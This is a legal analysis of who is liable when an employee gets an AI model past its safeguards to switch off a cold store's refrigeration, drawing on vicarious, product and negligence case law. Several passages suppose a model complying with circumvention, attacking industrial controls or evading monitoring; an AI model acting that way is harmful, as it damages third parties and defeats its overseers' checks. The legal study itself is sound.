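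The model did depart from the limits that the firm and the developer had set. Yao's scheme has no obvious place for this because it mostly deals with two sides, a user who authorizes and a system that complies or strays. When the user works for a firm, "authorized" has two meanings. The employee authorized the attack, but the firm had authorized only the planning of deliveries. A court that took the firm's view could call the attack a frolic, but it would be the employee's frolic, which the rules for human employees already cover.

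Yao's main remedy, which would require an agent to describe any high-risk act and get approval before carrying it out, is also much less effective here. It would protect users like Heyneman from surprises, but a saboteur would approve the act. Yao comes closest to this problem when discussing users who knowingly switch an agent to an autonomous mode. That choice may increase the user's share of the blame, but it does not excuse a design that lets the agent do serious harm to third parties without narrower permissions, warnings or a fresh check. Of these, only narrower permissions would have stopped the cold-store employee, and only if the employee could not change them. The log would still be useful because it could show whether the firm's monitoring had raised an alert and whether the model had encountered clear signs of sabotage.

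### Borrowed servants

Under the borrowed-servant rule, a person who takes control of another employer's worker may become liable for what the worker does in that time. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith* (1946), a harbor authority hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The contract said that the driver was to be the stevedores' servant. The House of Lords still held the harbor authority liable, because the stevedores could tell him which cargo to move but not how to work the crane. American courts also generally presume that the lending employer remains liable.

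The firm would argue that a user who circumvents the model's safeguards becomes its temporary master. This argument has some force, since the user has displaced the instructions meant to govern the model. But the user usually chooses the target and leaves the model to work out the steps, much as the stevedores left the crane to its driver. The developer that trained the model and the firm that sets its permissions and can switch it off largely keep control over how it works. The firm would have a stronger argument that control had passed to the user if the log recorded the user dictating each step.

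Lending also implies permission. The firm let the employee use the model for planning, and taking it over to attack a third party looks more like using it without permission. An owner who wants the firm to pay could therefore argue that the model was never properly lent and remained the firm's worker. The owner would gain nothing from proving a transfer, since the user is already liable for a deliberate wrong and cannot pay. The rule would mainly help a firm escape liability, but not when the user is the firm's own employee. The temporary master would then also be the firm's servant, and the court would still have to ask whether the employee acted within the scope of employment. The rule fits best where a customer has taken over a firm's booking assistant.

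Lior considers a hacker who seizes an AI system from outside. She calls the hacker an "ad-hoc principal" but expects that person will usually be hard to find. She would then look to the designer, programmer or manufacturer, because an owner or operator can do little to prevent hacking. With an authorized user, however, the firm chose the person, issued the account and could have revoked it. By Lior's measure of control, the firm is therefore a much stronger candidate for principal than the owner of a hacked device.

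### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan names Lior's article among the proposals he opposes. He mainly objects that vicarious liability makes a court examine the wrong conduct. To hold an employer vicariously liable, a victim has to show that the employee committed a tort, so a court would have to ask whether the model behaved badly rather than whether the developer did.

In one of his examples, a user who wants to make a chemical weapon gets past a model's safeguards by convincing it that the purpose is defensive. If the model made every inquiry that a careful person would have made, it committed no "tort" and the developer is not vicariously liable, even though the developer may have failed to run reasonable monitoring that would have detected the user's intentions. The cold-store owner's claim would therefore depend on how the employee got past the safeguards. It could succeed if the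 model complied despite plain signs of sabotage, and fail if the employee deceived the model skillfully, though the same food would have spoiled in either case.

Defenders can answer that employment law tolerates the same gap. If a con man tricks a careful warehouse clerk into releasing goods, the clerk has not been negligent, so a victim would have to show that the employer's own procedures were poor. AI law could likewise combine vicarious liability with negligence. Ramakrishnan accepts that this would fill the gap but thinks it would create a perverse incentive.

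He imagines a developer choosing between two ways to protect a dangerous capability, such as one useful for cyberattacks. It can train the model to refuse when it detects signs of bad intent, or it can verify users' identities and give those who pass a version that complies readily. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten attacks succeed under trained refusals, all by users who showed no detectable sign of bad intent, and four succeed under identity checks, all by verified users who did show such signs. A court might call the model careful in the ten cases and careless in the four. The developer would then pay damages for four attacks if it chose identity checks, the safer method, and for none if it chose trained refusals.

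This objection is strong against a rule that makes liability depend on how carefully the model behaved. It does not apply to a rule under which the developer pays for every successful attack, since ten attacks would then cost it more than four. Lior sometimes seems to suggest such a rule when discussing strict liability. But a developer that pays however carefully the model behaved is not in the position of an employer, so the comparison with staff does not help justify that rule.

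In other examples, liability depends on technical accidents. If a model makes up an answer that a poisonous mushroom is edible, a court might call it negligent, as it would a professional who made up advice. If the model took the answer from a faulty database that the developer had connected to it, a court would have to ask whether the model should have trusted its developer. A suicidal user might reveal the danger to one chatbot and return a week later to another on the same site, which supplies harmful information. The second chatbot had no warning, so it was not "negligent", though the developer could have passed the warning on.

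Careful behavior is also hard to define for a model. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis proposes that an algorithm is negligent if its injury rate is higher than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same kind of thing. That test suits self-driving cars, which have accident rates per mile. Ramakrishnan doubts that it suits general-purpose models, because there is no natural comparison group for, say, a household assistant whose malfunction burns the house down. A comparison group would be at least as hard to find for circumvention, since nobody records how often human planners give in to a colleague's request to sabotage a cold store.

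Once a developer has released a model's weights and someone else is running a copy, Ramakrishnan argues, the model no longer acts on the developer's behalf, any more than a young man trained by a charity acts for the charity when he later does wrong in another job. Vicarious liability therefore cannot reach even a developer that released a dangerous model without taking any care, although victims of a weapon built with the model's help should plausibly have a claim. He is less sure about a developer whose safeguards somebody else removed, because liability there could make open release unaffordable. Under Lior's control test, the person running the copy would be the principal and so in theory liable, but that person may be the one who did the harm and may have no money.

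### Fraud and emotional harm

Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability has one significant advantage over negligence, in that it can cover losses other than injury and property damage. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, and a lender that relied on it lost money. The New York court denied the lender's negligence claim because the lender had no special relationship with the accountants. By the same logic, a developer would not be liable in negligence if its poorly tested model cheated a stranger out of money. The law is similarly reluctant to compensate negligently caused emotional distress, which could leave a child without a remedy after a chatbot's sexualized conversations. Nor does negligence ordinarily cover wrongful detention, such as when a store's security system locks in an innocent shopper. An employer is liable for fraud that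 an employee commits within the scope of employment, so treating the model as an employee could provide a remedy in all these cases.

Ramakrishnan would fill the gap by extending negligence. Developers would owe a duty to take care not to release agents whose behavior would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. He argues that some developers have already promised governments as much, and that a narrower version of the duty could cover companies that nobody would call the model's employer, such as a testing firm or a data supplier. Defenders of vicarious liability can reply that he too is asking judges to make new law, and that the victim would still have to prove the developer was careless.

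The cold-store owner does not need either solution, because the loss is property damage. The solutions would matter if the employee had used the model to swindle the store's customers instead. Even then, Ramakrishnan's duty might not help, since he designed it for rogue agents, and here a person would have directed the fraud. He rejects a general duty not to enable other people's frauds because it would expose a programming teacher to a lawsuit whenever a former pupil turned to crime. A model that commits fraud because its user got round the safeguards falls somewhere between the rogue agent and the pupil, and he does not say which it resembles more.

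## Does defeating the safeguard excuse the developer under product liability?

The cold store's owner could also bring a product liability claim, which treats the model as a machine instead of a worker. The owner would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect led to the spoiled food. The employee's motive and the quality of the firm's supervision would not be part of the claim. The developer's two main replies are that a model on a server is not a product, and that the person who defeated the safeguard is responsible for what followed.

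### Is a hosted model a product?

A federal judge in the Middle District of Florida considered a similar question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind the app Character A.I. after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, took his own life following months of conversations with its chatbots. The company argued that it provided a service. Florida imposes strict product liability only for a "product" but has no firm definition of the word. The state follows section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, whose examples are physical objects such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words or images as products, and they disagree about social media platforms.

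The judge held that the app was a product only so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, and not from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. Garcia's objections to sexual conversations and remarks about suicide concerned content. One precedent was a Florida trial court's decision that Lyft's app was a product, in a suit by someone struck by a driver whom the app had allegedly distracted.

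The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so it did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The judge also declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment, so the company could raise the point again. A federal trial judge's reading of Florida law does not bind other courts. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggested that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

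The cold store's owner would have an easier case than Garcia in one respect, because the complaint is about commands the model sent to switch off a refrigeration plant, not about ideas. The case would be harder in another respect, because *Garcia* concerned a finished consumer app, whereas the logistics firm rents a general-purpose model.

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues that courts should ask whether the reasons for strict liability apply to software, above all mass production and the risk of widespread harm, instead of whether software is tangible. She criticizes a case in which mushroom foragers fell severely ill after relying on a guidebook. The court rejected their product claim against the publisher, although other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. Under her approach, off-the-shelf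 software is a product, while software made for one customer is more like a service. The logistics firm's model would count as a product if the firm uses the same version as everyone else. A version fine-tuned on the firm's own records might count as a service, and the owner would then have to prove negligence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive avoids this argument by counting software as a product.

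### Two tests for a defective design

A product can be defective because the factory made it badly, because its design is unsafe, or because the maker gave inadequate warnings. When a user defeats a model's safeguards with prompts, the model is usually working as its developer built it, so the owner's main claim would be that the design is unsafe.

Courts use two tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-benefit (or risk-utility) test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its advantages. Sharkey reports that most American courts now use some form of the risk-benefit test.

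California uses both the consumer-expectations test and the risk-benefit test. Under its standard jury instruction on risk-benefit, 1204, once the plaintiff proves that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and that design's cost and disadvantages. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* test is harder for plaintiffs to satisfy because they must identify a reasonable alternative design, but few states have adopted that requirement in full.

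The consumer expectations test does little to help the cold store's owner, who was never the consumer. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued companies that made ammonium nitrate fertilizer, the bomb's main ingredient. The federal appeals court rejected the product claim because the ordinary consumer of fertilizer is a farmer, and nobody had alleged that the fertilizer was more dangerous than farmers expected. Some states, such as Florida, allow injured bystanders to sue, but that does not make the bystander's expectations the standard.

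The owner could rely on the logistics firm's expectations instead. The firm bought the model to plan deliveries and would surely be surprised if it attacked a refrigeration plant. The developer would answer that it had published test results showing that its safeguards sometimes fail. If that defense worked, a developer could protect itself by disclosing a weak safeguard without improving it, which is a good reason to prefer the risk-benefit test here.

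### What a safer safeguard would be

For a safeguard, a safer alternative design is another way of building the same service that would have stopped this employee without spoiling the service for everyone else. It might be a filter that examines the commands a model sends as well as the words it receives, or an identity check before the model will help with hacking. Rival systems are useful evidence because AISI's testers took longer to break some than others, which suggests that stronger safeguards were feasible. The owner would still have to persuade a jury that a stronger safeguard would have stopped this employee, and a patient employee might have got through anyway.

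The main drawback of a stronger safeguard may be the legitimate work it blocks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a stricter filter would prevent one $10 million attack every two years, a benefit of $5 million a year. If it also wrongly refused 50,000 requests a year, each costing a user $40 in lost time, the cost would be $2 million a year, and leaving out the filter would look like a defect. If it wrongly refused 500,000, the cost would be $20 million, and the developer should win. The case could therefore depend on a refusal rate that the developer can measure and the owner cannot, which is an argument for California's rule that the maker must prove its design was worth the risk.

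Machine guards are easier to judge than model safeguards because they mostly protect hurried or careless people, and a good one works about as well in its tenth year as in its first. A model's safeguard has to stop people who are trying to defeat it and who learn from each failure. A filter that looks clearly better in a laboratory comparison may be much less effective a month after its release, and the risk-benefit test should account for that.

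### Machines whose guards someone removed

The closest precedents involve factory machines, and the one most favorable to developers is the New York Court of Appeals' *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co.* (1980). Gerald Robinson worked at a company that molded plastic beads. The molding machine had a safety gate, and an electrical interlock kept the machine from running while the gate was open. His employer wanted to mold beads onto a continuous nylon cord, so it cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window. Robinson's hand went through the hole and the mold closed on it.

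A jury assigned 40% of the liability to the machine's maker, Reed-Prentice, but New York's highest court dismissed the claim because the machine had been safe when sold and the employer had made it dangerous. The court held that foreseeability does not matter when someone else "affirmatively abuses a product by consciously bypassing built-in safety features", and that a maker has no duty to design safety features that nobody can circumvent.

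The maker's representatives had visited the plant and seen holes in the gates of identical machines, and the maker had written to the employer to complain. Judge Fuchsberg, dissenting, noted that this was the fourth such machine the employer had bought. A two-handed control costing $200 or a redesigned gate costing $400 to $500 would have solved the problem, on a machine priced at $28,000. *Robinson* therefore protects even a maker that knew how a customer would defeat the guard and could have prevented it for under 2% of the price.

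Later New York cases limit that protection. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals held that a victim whose design claim fails under *Robinson* may still sue for failure to warn, because the reasons for limiting a maker's duty to design against later changes apply less, or not at all, to its duty to warn. Luis Liriano had lost his hand and forearm in a meat grinder after his employer removed the guard. Hobart, the maker, knew that customers were removing guards, but the grinder carried no warning about it. According to Pfotenhauer's case brief, *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, the jury assigned 95% of the companies' liability to the employer and 5% to Hobart, and a third of the total responsibility to Liriano himself.

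*Robinson* also does not protect a company that builds a product to work without its guard. In the New York Appellate Division's *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc.* (1985), a roll of paper fell on the head of a worker whose forklift was missing its overhead guard. The judges contrasted the case with *Robinson*, where the employer had permanently ruined the gate by cutting holes in it, which nobody could say the maker intended. In a similar ruling published by New York Courts, the owner of a baler had added a service platform. The maker could not call the platform an unauthorized change at that stage of the case, because it had encouraged the use of one.

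The most important limit comes from the New York Court of Appeals' *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014). A farmer's post-hole digger had a plastic shield over its rotating parts. The shield wore out over several years, partly because he drilled so deep that it hit the ground. He threw it away and did not buy a $40 replacement. Jessica Bowers, 16, was helping her stepfather use the borrowed digger when it caught her jacket and severed her arm. A jury awarded about $8.8 million and assigned 30% of the liability to the farmer and most of the rest to the companies that made and distributed the machine.

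The court upheld the verdict because a maker cannot rely on *Robinson* if the safety feature was itself badly designed when sold. An engineer at one company admitted that the shield had sometimes touched the ground in field tests, but nobody had tested how much contact with the ground it could withstand. Judge Smith dissented, arguing that a plaintiff in a design case always has to show something like negligence, so a rule that protects only careful makers is meaningless. He had a point, and the same problem arises in an AI case. *Robinson* adds little to the ordinary rules if a developer can be liable whenever its safeguard was poorly designed, but otherwise it protects even developers who knew that their safeguards were weak.

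New Jersey starts with whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration or misuse. In *Soler v. Castmaster, Div. of HPM Corp* (1984), the manufacturer sold a die-casting machine without a safety gate or interlock. The operator started each cycle by pressing a button. Manuel Soler's employer added a gate and a trip wire that started the cycles automatically, and the machine closed on Soler's hand while he was freeing a jammed part. The trial judge dismissed the case because the employer had turned the machine into something quite different. The New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a new trial, holding that a manufacturer can be liable despite a substantial change if the original defect contributed to the accident. It can also be liable for the results of an alteration or misuse that it could have foreseen and could have prevented or reduced.

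Under the New Jersey Courts' model instruction, jurors decide whether the misuse or alteration was reasonably foreseeable when the product left the maker's control. The maker need not have actually foreseen it. Reed-Prentice did foresee the hole in the gate, so Robinson would have had a much better chance in New Jersey.

### Does circumvention amount to removing the guard?

A developer will rely heavily on *Robinson*, whose phrase about consciously bypassing safety features closely fits circumvention. The court, however, was describing a product that somebody had physically altered after the maker had parted with it. The cold-store employee altered nothing, and the next user had the same model with the same safeguards. The developer could reply that for that one session the safeguard was as useless as a gate with a hole in it. But a guard that fails while intact is more likely to have a design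 flaw than one that somebody has sawn through, which brings the case closer to *Hoover*.

*Hoover* does not settle the matter for the owner. The court distinguished the farmer from the employer in *Robinson* partly because the farmer had not set out to defeat the shield, whereas the cold-store employee deliberately defeated the model's safeguards. One determined attacker's success should not by itself prove that the design was defective, or developers would be liable for every circumvention. The owner would need evidence like that in *Hoover*, for example that the developer knew of a common kind of attack and never tested its safeguards against it.

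The owner has a better argument about timing. New York judges a product's safety as of the moment it leaves the manufacturer, partly because a manufacturer cannot track how its machines are used in every factory. A hosted model never leaves the developer in that sense. The developer supplies the model again with each request and can change it for all users at once. Where the developer runs the service itself, it can also see much of how people use the model. A weakness that nobody knew about at launch might therefore count against the developer if it was well known by the day of the attack.

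Even makers of ordinary machines have some duties after a sale. Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*, a law firm's account of New Jersey law, quotes an appeal court on a machine that had no guard. The court recognized a continuing duty to correct a design defect that existed when the machine was sold, but only as far as the technology of that time allowed. It also recognized a separate duty to warn, no matter when the maker learned of the danger. The technological limit is fair to a company that no longer has access to the machines it sold, but it is much less convincing for a developer that updates its model every few weeks.

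The developer could also raise the misuse defense, arguing that the harm came from a use it neither intended nor could reasonably foresee. OpenAI has raised misuse in *Raine*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. The defense is weak in circumvention cases because foreseeability is easy to prove. Developers forbid circumvention in their terms of use and pay people to attempt it before release, and public records such as Gray Swan's list successful attempts. Under *Soler*, however, courts also consider whether the maker could have prevented or reduced the harm, so even in New Jersey the owner would need evidence of a better safeguard.

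Altered models are closer to the machine in *Robinson*, especially when a stranger has trained the safeguards out of downloaded weights. Fine-tuning through the developer's service is an intermediate case because the developer could have checked the training examples and tested the resulting model.

| What happens | Under New York's rule | Under New Jersey's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A user circumvents the safeguards of a hosted model | Unsettled; the owner needs evidence that the safeguard was badly designed | A jury probably decides whether the developer could have foreseen and reduced the harm |
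| A customer relaxes a filter through a setting the developer provides | *Robinson* probably gives no protection | A jury probably decides |
| A customer trains the safeguards away through the developer's service | The developer has a better defense, weakened by its continuing control | A jury probably decides |
| A stranger strips the safeguards from downloaded weights | The design claim probably fails; a warning claim may survive | The change is foreseeable, but the owner must show the developer could have reduced the risk |

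None of the rulings discussed here applied the guard cases to a circumvented model, so the table rests on analogy. The cold-store case belongs in the first row. The owner would have a reasonable chance of reaching a jury in New Jersey and a weaker one in New York. In either state, the developer would also argue that a deliberate crime broke the chain of causation, a defense that applies to negligence as well as product liability.

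The owner would probably lose a warning claim like Liriano's. Liriano could have been more careful if the grinder had carried a notice, but the saboteur already knew what he was doing, and the developer had no contact with the cold store. The logistics firm was the only party worth warning. It might have kept the planning assistant off outside networks if the developer had told it how easily staff could get past the safeguards. The developer would answer that the firm already knew. Under the Florida rules described in *Garcia*, a plaintiff who knew of the danger loses a claim for failure to warn, and a court might well apply the same reasoning to a customer who knew.

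### Models inside other companies' products

A developer often supplies a model that another business builds into its own software, which makes the model look like a component. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), sailors had breathed asbestos from insulation and replacement parts that other companies supplied for use with the defendants' pumps and valves on Navy ships. The California Supreme Court held that the pump and valve makers were not liable merely because they could foresee that the Navy would use the products together. They would have been liable if their own products had contributed substantially to the harm, or if they had participated substantially in creating the dangerous combination.

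If the logistics firm had built its planning assistant itself and connected the model to the internet, the developer would compare that connection to the asbestos, a hazard that somebody else added. The comparison seems weak in the cold-store case because the model worked out how to attack the plant, so the developer's product contributed to the harm. It would be stronger if the model had only produced an accurate list of temperatures and the firm's software had misread it and shut off the cooling.

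In *Garcia*, the judge applied Florida's version of the rule to Google. A supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. The plaintiff alleged that Google contributed technology to the model behind the app and helped to integrate it, and the judge let that claim proceed. The judge also said that Google would not have supplied a component if the app's makers had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. That would protect a company that publishes research, but perhaps not one that posts a model's weights, because the weights are a component of the finished product.

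Sharkey takes a wider view of suppliers' duties. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that makers of bare-metal ship equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. She suggests that a company might likewise have to warn or build safeguards once it learns that others are fine-tuning its image generator on child sexual abuse material. But *DeVries* is a maritime decision, and the duty applies where the equipment requires the dangerous part. A delivery planner works without anyone circumventing its safeguards, so *O'Neil* is probably the better guide outside maritime law, at least in California.

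### Is poor monitoring a design defect?

Some of the most useful safeguards, such as monitoring and account bans, work outside the model. Ramakrishnan objects that product liability misleadingly separates products from procedures. A refusal trained into the model is part of the product, but a company's failure to monitor how people use the model is conduct, not a design defect. A court that looked only at the design could miss the developer's most serious mistake. Ramakrishnan also criticizes the doctrine's special concern for consumers, which *Gaines-Tabb* illustrates, and sees gaps in its coverage of open releases and models used only internally.

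The first objection applies more to some failures than to others. In *Garcia*, the judge treated the lack of age checks and of a reporting mechanism as possible defects in the app. By the same reasoning, a service sold without automatic detection of attacks on industrial equipment could have a defective design, because the developer chose to leave that feature out. But suppose the software detected the employee's first attempt and sent an alert, which a reviewer closed without reading. Because the design worked and the reviewer was careless, the cold store's owner would have a weak product claim but a good argument that the developer was negligent.

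Sharkey's essay predates Ramakrishnan's article but suggests a response to it. She argues that a maker's duties continue after sale. The *Restatement (Third)* requires a seller to warn customers when it learns, or should have learned, that its product poses a substantial risk, and courts have imposed continuing duties on makers of drugs and medical devices. In her view, a developer could not test a model before release and then ignore what users do with it. She also sees the focus on products as an advantage because victims know little about what happens inside an AI company, and a defect in the model may be easier to show than a lapse in the company's practices.

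Her answer covers a developer that learns of a way around its safeguards and doesn't fix it for months. It is less help to the owner whose alert went unread, because a duty to warn customers doesn't require the developer to supervise one customer's employee. Post-sale duties also generally depend on what was reasonable, so where they cover monitoring, the claim looks much like negligence.

Whether a claim is brought in strict product liability or negligence can still affect who pays. In California, the burden of proof favors the victim in a strict liability design claim but not in a negligence claim. Strict liability also extends to companies that only sold the product. In *Hoover*, the dealer that sold the digger bore 2% of the liability although it had no part in its design. This could matter to a cloud host that resells access to a model.

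The two scholars also disagree about how liability affects what developers learn. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models, while Sharkey expects lawsuits to bring such information out. Design-defect law weakens the incentive to avoid investigating. The notes to a model instruction from New Jersey Courts hold a maker to the knowledge of an expert in its field and treat it as having known of any design danger that the evidence at trial reveals. In *Hoover*, the absence of tests helped the injured girl's case. Under these rules, a developer that skipped safety testing could not plead ignorance, but one that tested thoroughly, found a weakness and released the model anyway would still have created a document that could hurt it at trial.

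## When must a developer take care against its own user's deliberate wrongdoing?

If a reviewer at the developer closed an alert about the cold-store employee without reading it, the store's owner's best claim is negligence. The developer will answer that its user attacked the store and that it merely failed to stop him. It might argue that his crime was a superseding cause, a later act that relieves an earlier careless party of liability, or that it owed the owner no duty to guard against other people's crimes. The causation argument has weakened over time, so the duty argument now matters more.

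### When a crime breaks the chain of causation

Judges used to look for the last cause of an injury and often excused anyone whose carelessness came before it. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, give the example of an engineer who carelessly fails to sound his train's horn, after which a motorist carelessly pushes a stopped car into the train's path. Under the old approach, only the motorist pays, even if the horn would have saved the person in the stopped car.

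The American Law Institute rejected that approach in the physical and emotional harm volume of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" someone else's misconduct. Under section 34, a careless party remains liable despite another person's independent act if the harm results from the risks that made the party's conduct careless. The engineer and the motorist would both be liable, and a jury would divide the damages between them.

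The reasoning fits safeguards well. A developer installs a safeguard against cyberattacks because some users will attempt them. If it does so carelessly and a user then carries out a cyberattack, it makes little sense to excuse the developer because of the attack, which is what the care was meant to prevent.

Section 34 still excuses a careless party when the later act is a freak event. In another of Goldberg and Zipursky's examples, a carmaker is not liable when its badly made car stalls on a railway crossing and an engineer in a foul mood deliberately runs it down. Crime is also generally harder to foresee than carelessness. An opinion in *Hoyt v. Gutterz* (Supreme Court of Iowa, 2013) quotes the drafters' caution that the prospect of crime is significantly lower than that of carelessness. That matters less for AI misuse, which is easy to foresee for the same reasons that weaken the misuse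 defense. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that many developers acknowledge that misuse is possible.

### Does the developer owe a duty at all?

Under section 7 of the same *Restatement*, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, including property damage, ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. Under section 37, anyone whose conduct creates no such risk owes no duty unless a special one applies. The result can therefore depend on what "creates a risk" means, and Stapleton (2009) points out that the drafters never defined the phrase. The owner would argue that the developer creates a risk by offering a model that can break into refrigeration controls, while the developer would argue that the employee created it.

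State judges do not have to follow the *Restatement*. Steenson (2023) reports that some states have rejected its approach to duty and that others still consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. Considering foreseeability at that stage affects who decides the case, because a judge rules on duty and can dismiss a claim at the start, while a jury usually decides whether the defendant was careless.

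Goldberg and Zipursky argue that the institute misdescribed the law, because courts have never recognized a general duty not to make other people's wrongs easier. When courts hold someone liable alongside a later wrongdoer, they rely on narrower grounds. The defendant may have acted together with the wrongdoer, as in a drag race, where both drivers are liable even though only one car hits the victim. Its conduct may have been dangerous whatever anyone else did, like driving a train toward a crossing without sounding the horn. Or it may have had a specific duty to protect the victim or control the wrongdoer. A weak safeguard against sabotage is dangerous only because somebody may commit sabotage, so on this account the cold store's owner would need to establish a specific duty.

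### Sellers of cars, guns, bullets and fertilizer

Many rulings on sellers support Goldberg and Zipursky. Most states that have considered the question do not treat the outright sale of a car as negligent entrustment, whatever the seller knew about the driver. Courts have also rejected claims against banks that financed bad drivers' cars and against phone makers whose products distracted drivers. But in *Vince v. Wilson* (1989), Vermont's highest court allowed claims against a woman who paid for her grandnephew's car, knowing that he had no license and abused drugs or alcohol, and against the dealer who sold it.

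Gun makers have generally won lawsuits over shootings. New York's highest court ruled for them in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), repeating that a defendant generally has no duty to control other people, even when it is able to. Halbrook (2004), a lawyer who has argued firearms cases before the US Supreme Court, lists similar decisions, including *Delahanty v. Hinckley* (1989), in which the victims had no special relationship with the manufacturers. Congress then gave the industry statutory protection in 2005.

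In *McCarthy v. Olin Corporation* (1997), a Second Circuit majority applying New York law held that an ammunition maker owed no duty to people shot with its bullets, even if it could have foreseen the criminal misuse. In December 1993, Colin Ferguson killed six people and wounded nineteen on a Long Island commuter train using Olin's Black Talon bullets, which opened on impact into six sharp claws. Olin had developed the bullets for the police but also sold them to the public until a month before the shooting, and the plaintiffs argued that it should never have sold them to the public. The majority reasoned that Olin had no special relationship with Ferguson and could not control him. It also feared that the threat of limitless liability would drive lawful ammunition off the market.

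Judge Guido Calabresi dissented, mainly because he wanted New York's highest court to decide the question. He thought a jury could find the marketing careless. He rejected the trial judge's view that Ferguson's crime had broken the chain of causation, because under New York law an intervening act does not excuse a defendant when the risk of that act is "the very same risk which renders the actor negligent". He thought the only real doubt was whether a duty existed.

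A developer may find the Third Circuit's *Port Authority of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp* (1999) more useful than the ammunition case, because it involved an ordinary, useful product whose makers had not used a cheap safeguard. The World Trade Center's owner sued the makers of fertilizer that terrorists had allegedly used in the 1993 bombing. The complaint alleged that a process patented in 1968 stopped ammonium nitrate from detonating, added little cost, and had been royalty-free for any maker since 1985.

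The claim still failed on both duty and causation. The fertilizer was not explosive until the terrorists mixed it with other substances, and the makers had no control over it after the sale. The judges also thought that one accident fifty years earlier and scattered terrorist attacks showed only a remote possibility of such a bombing.

These reasons are weaker against the developer of a hosted model. The model itself worked out how to attack the cold store, and a developer that runs the service can still refuse a request or close an account. Users also routinely try to get around safeguards. William Hoeveler, a judge in the fertilizer case, agreed with the result but warned that it rested on a "slender and temporal reed", the unforeseeability of the crime. He added that experience and a failure to use available safeguards might in time create new duties.

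Continuing control also makes the developer look more like someone who lends a car than someone who sells one. Goldberg and Zipursky explain that a lender can be liable for entrusting a car to a bad driver because the lender can still forbid its use, a power the seller gives up. Under *Hamilton*, however, practical control does not by itself create a duty in New York. The Third Circuit also read New York law as protecting makers against even foreseeable tampering. It relied on a ruling about cyanide put in Tylenol capsules, although the same crime had happened four years earlier.

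### *Tarasoff* and the duty to act on a threat

The leading case on the other side began in August 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he would kill a young woman when she returned from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help confine Poddar. Officers detained him, decided he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior then ordered Moore's notes destroyed and told staff not to pursue confinement. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October.

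The judges had to assume at that stage that the parents' account was true. The trial judge dismissed the suit, but in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a majority of the Supreme Court of California allowed the parents to pursue claims against the therapists and the university. The majority accepted the general rule that nobody has to control another person's conduct or warn people about it, but applied an exception for defendants who have a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the potential victim. The exception applied because Poddar had been a patient, even though Tarasoff never had.

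The majority held that the duty arises when a therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else. The therapist must then use reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or calling the police. The judges drew on cases about doctors who had failed to warn a patient's family of a contagious disease. They also cited a federal ruling against the Veterans Administration, which had sent a psychiatric patient to work on a farm without telling the farmer about the patient's background. The patient borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her.

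The campus police had detained Poddar and knew why, but they owed Tarasoff no duty because they had no special relationship with either of them. Knowing about a threat was therefore not enough by itself to create a duty. California statutes protected the therapists from liability for failing to confine Poddar, so they could be liable only for failing to warn.

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists are poor at predicting violence and tend to overpredict it. The majority answered that therapists need only show the ordinary skill of their profession, and that a wrong prediction does not prove negligence. In any case, these therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. The defendants also argued that patients would not speak freely without confidentiality, but the majority replied that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril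 begins".

Two of the judges who disagreed raised points that matter for AI. Justice Mosk would have limited the duty to therapists who actually predicted violence, because he thought it unfair to hold other therapists to a professional standard for a skill the profession did not have. Justice Clark would have imposed no duty. He expected that a duty would cause patients to avoid treatment or hide their thoughts, lead therapists who feared lawsuits to warn too often and confine too many patients, and increase violence. He cited an estimate that as many as twenty harmless people were confined for every one who would commit a violent act.

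Whether a developer has a similar special relationship with its users is an open question. A developer does not treat its users, may have millions of them, and cannot have anyone confined. But it may be able to read the threat and cut off the means of carrying it out, which gives it more control over those means than Moore had. Lawsuits over the shootings at Tumbler Ridge, in British Columbia, and Florida State University may show how far courts will extend *Tarasoff* to AI companies. The cold store's owner would need courts to extend the duty further, because it concerned violence against people, not spoiled food.

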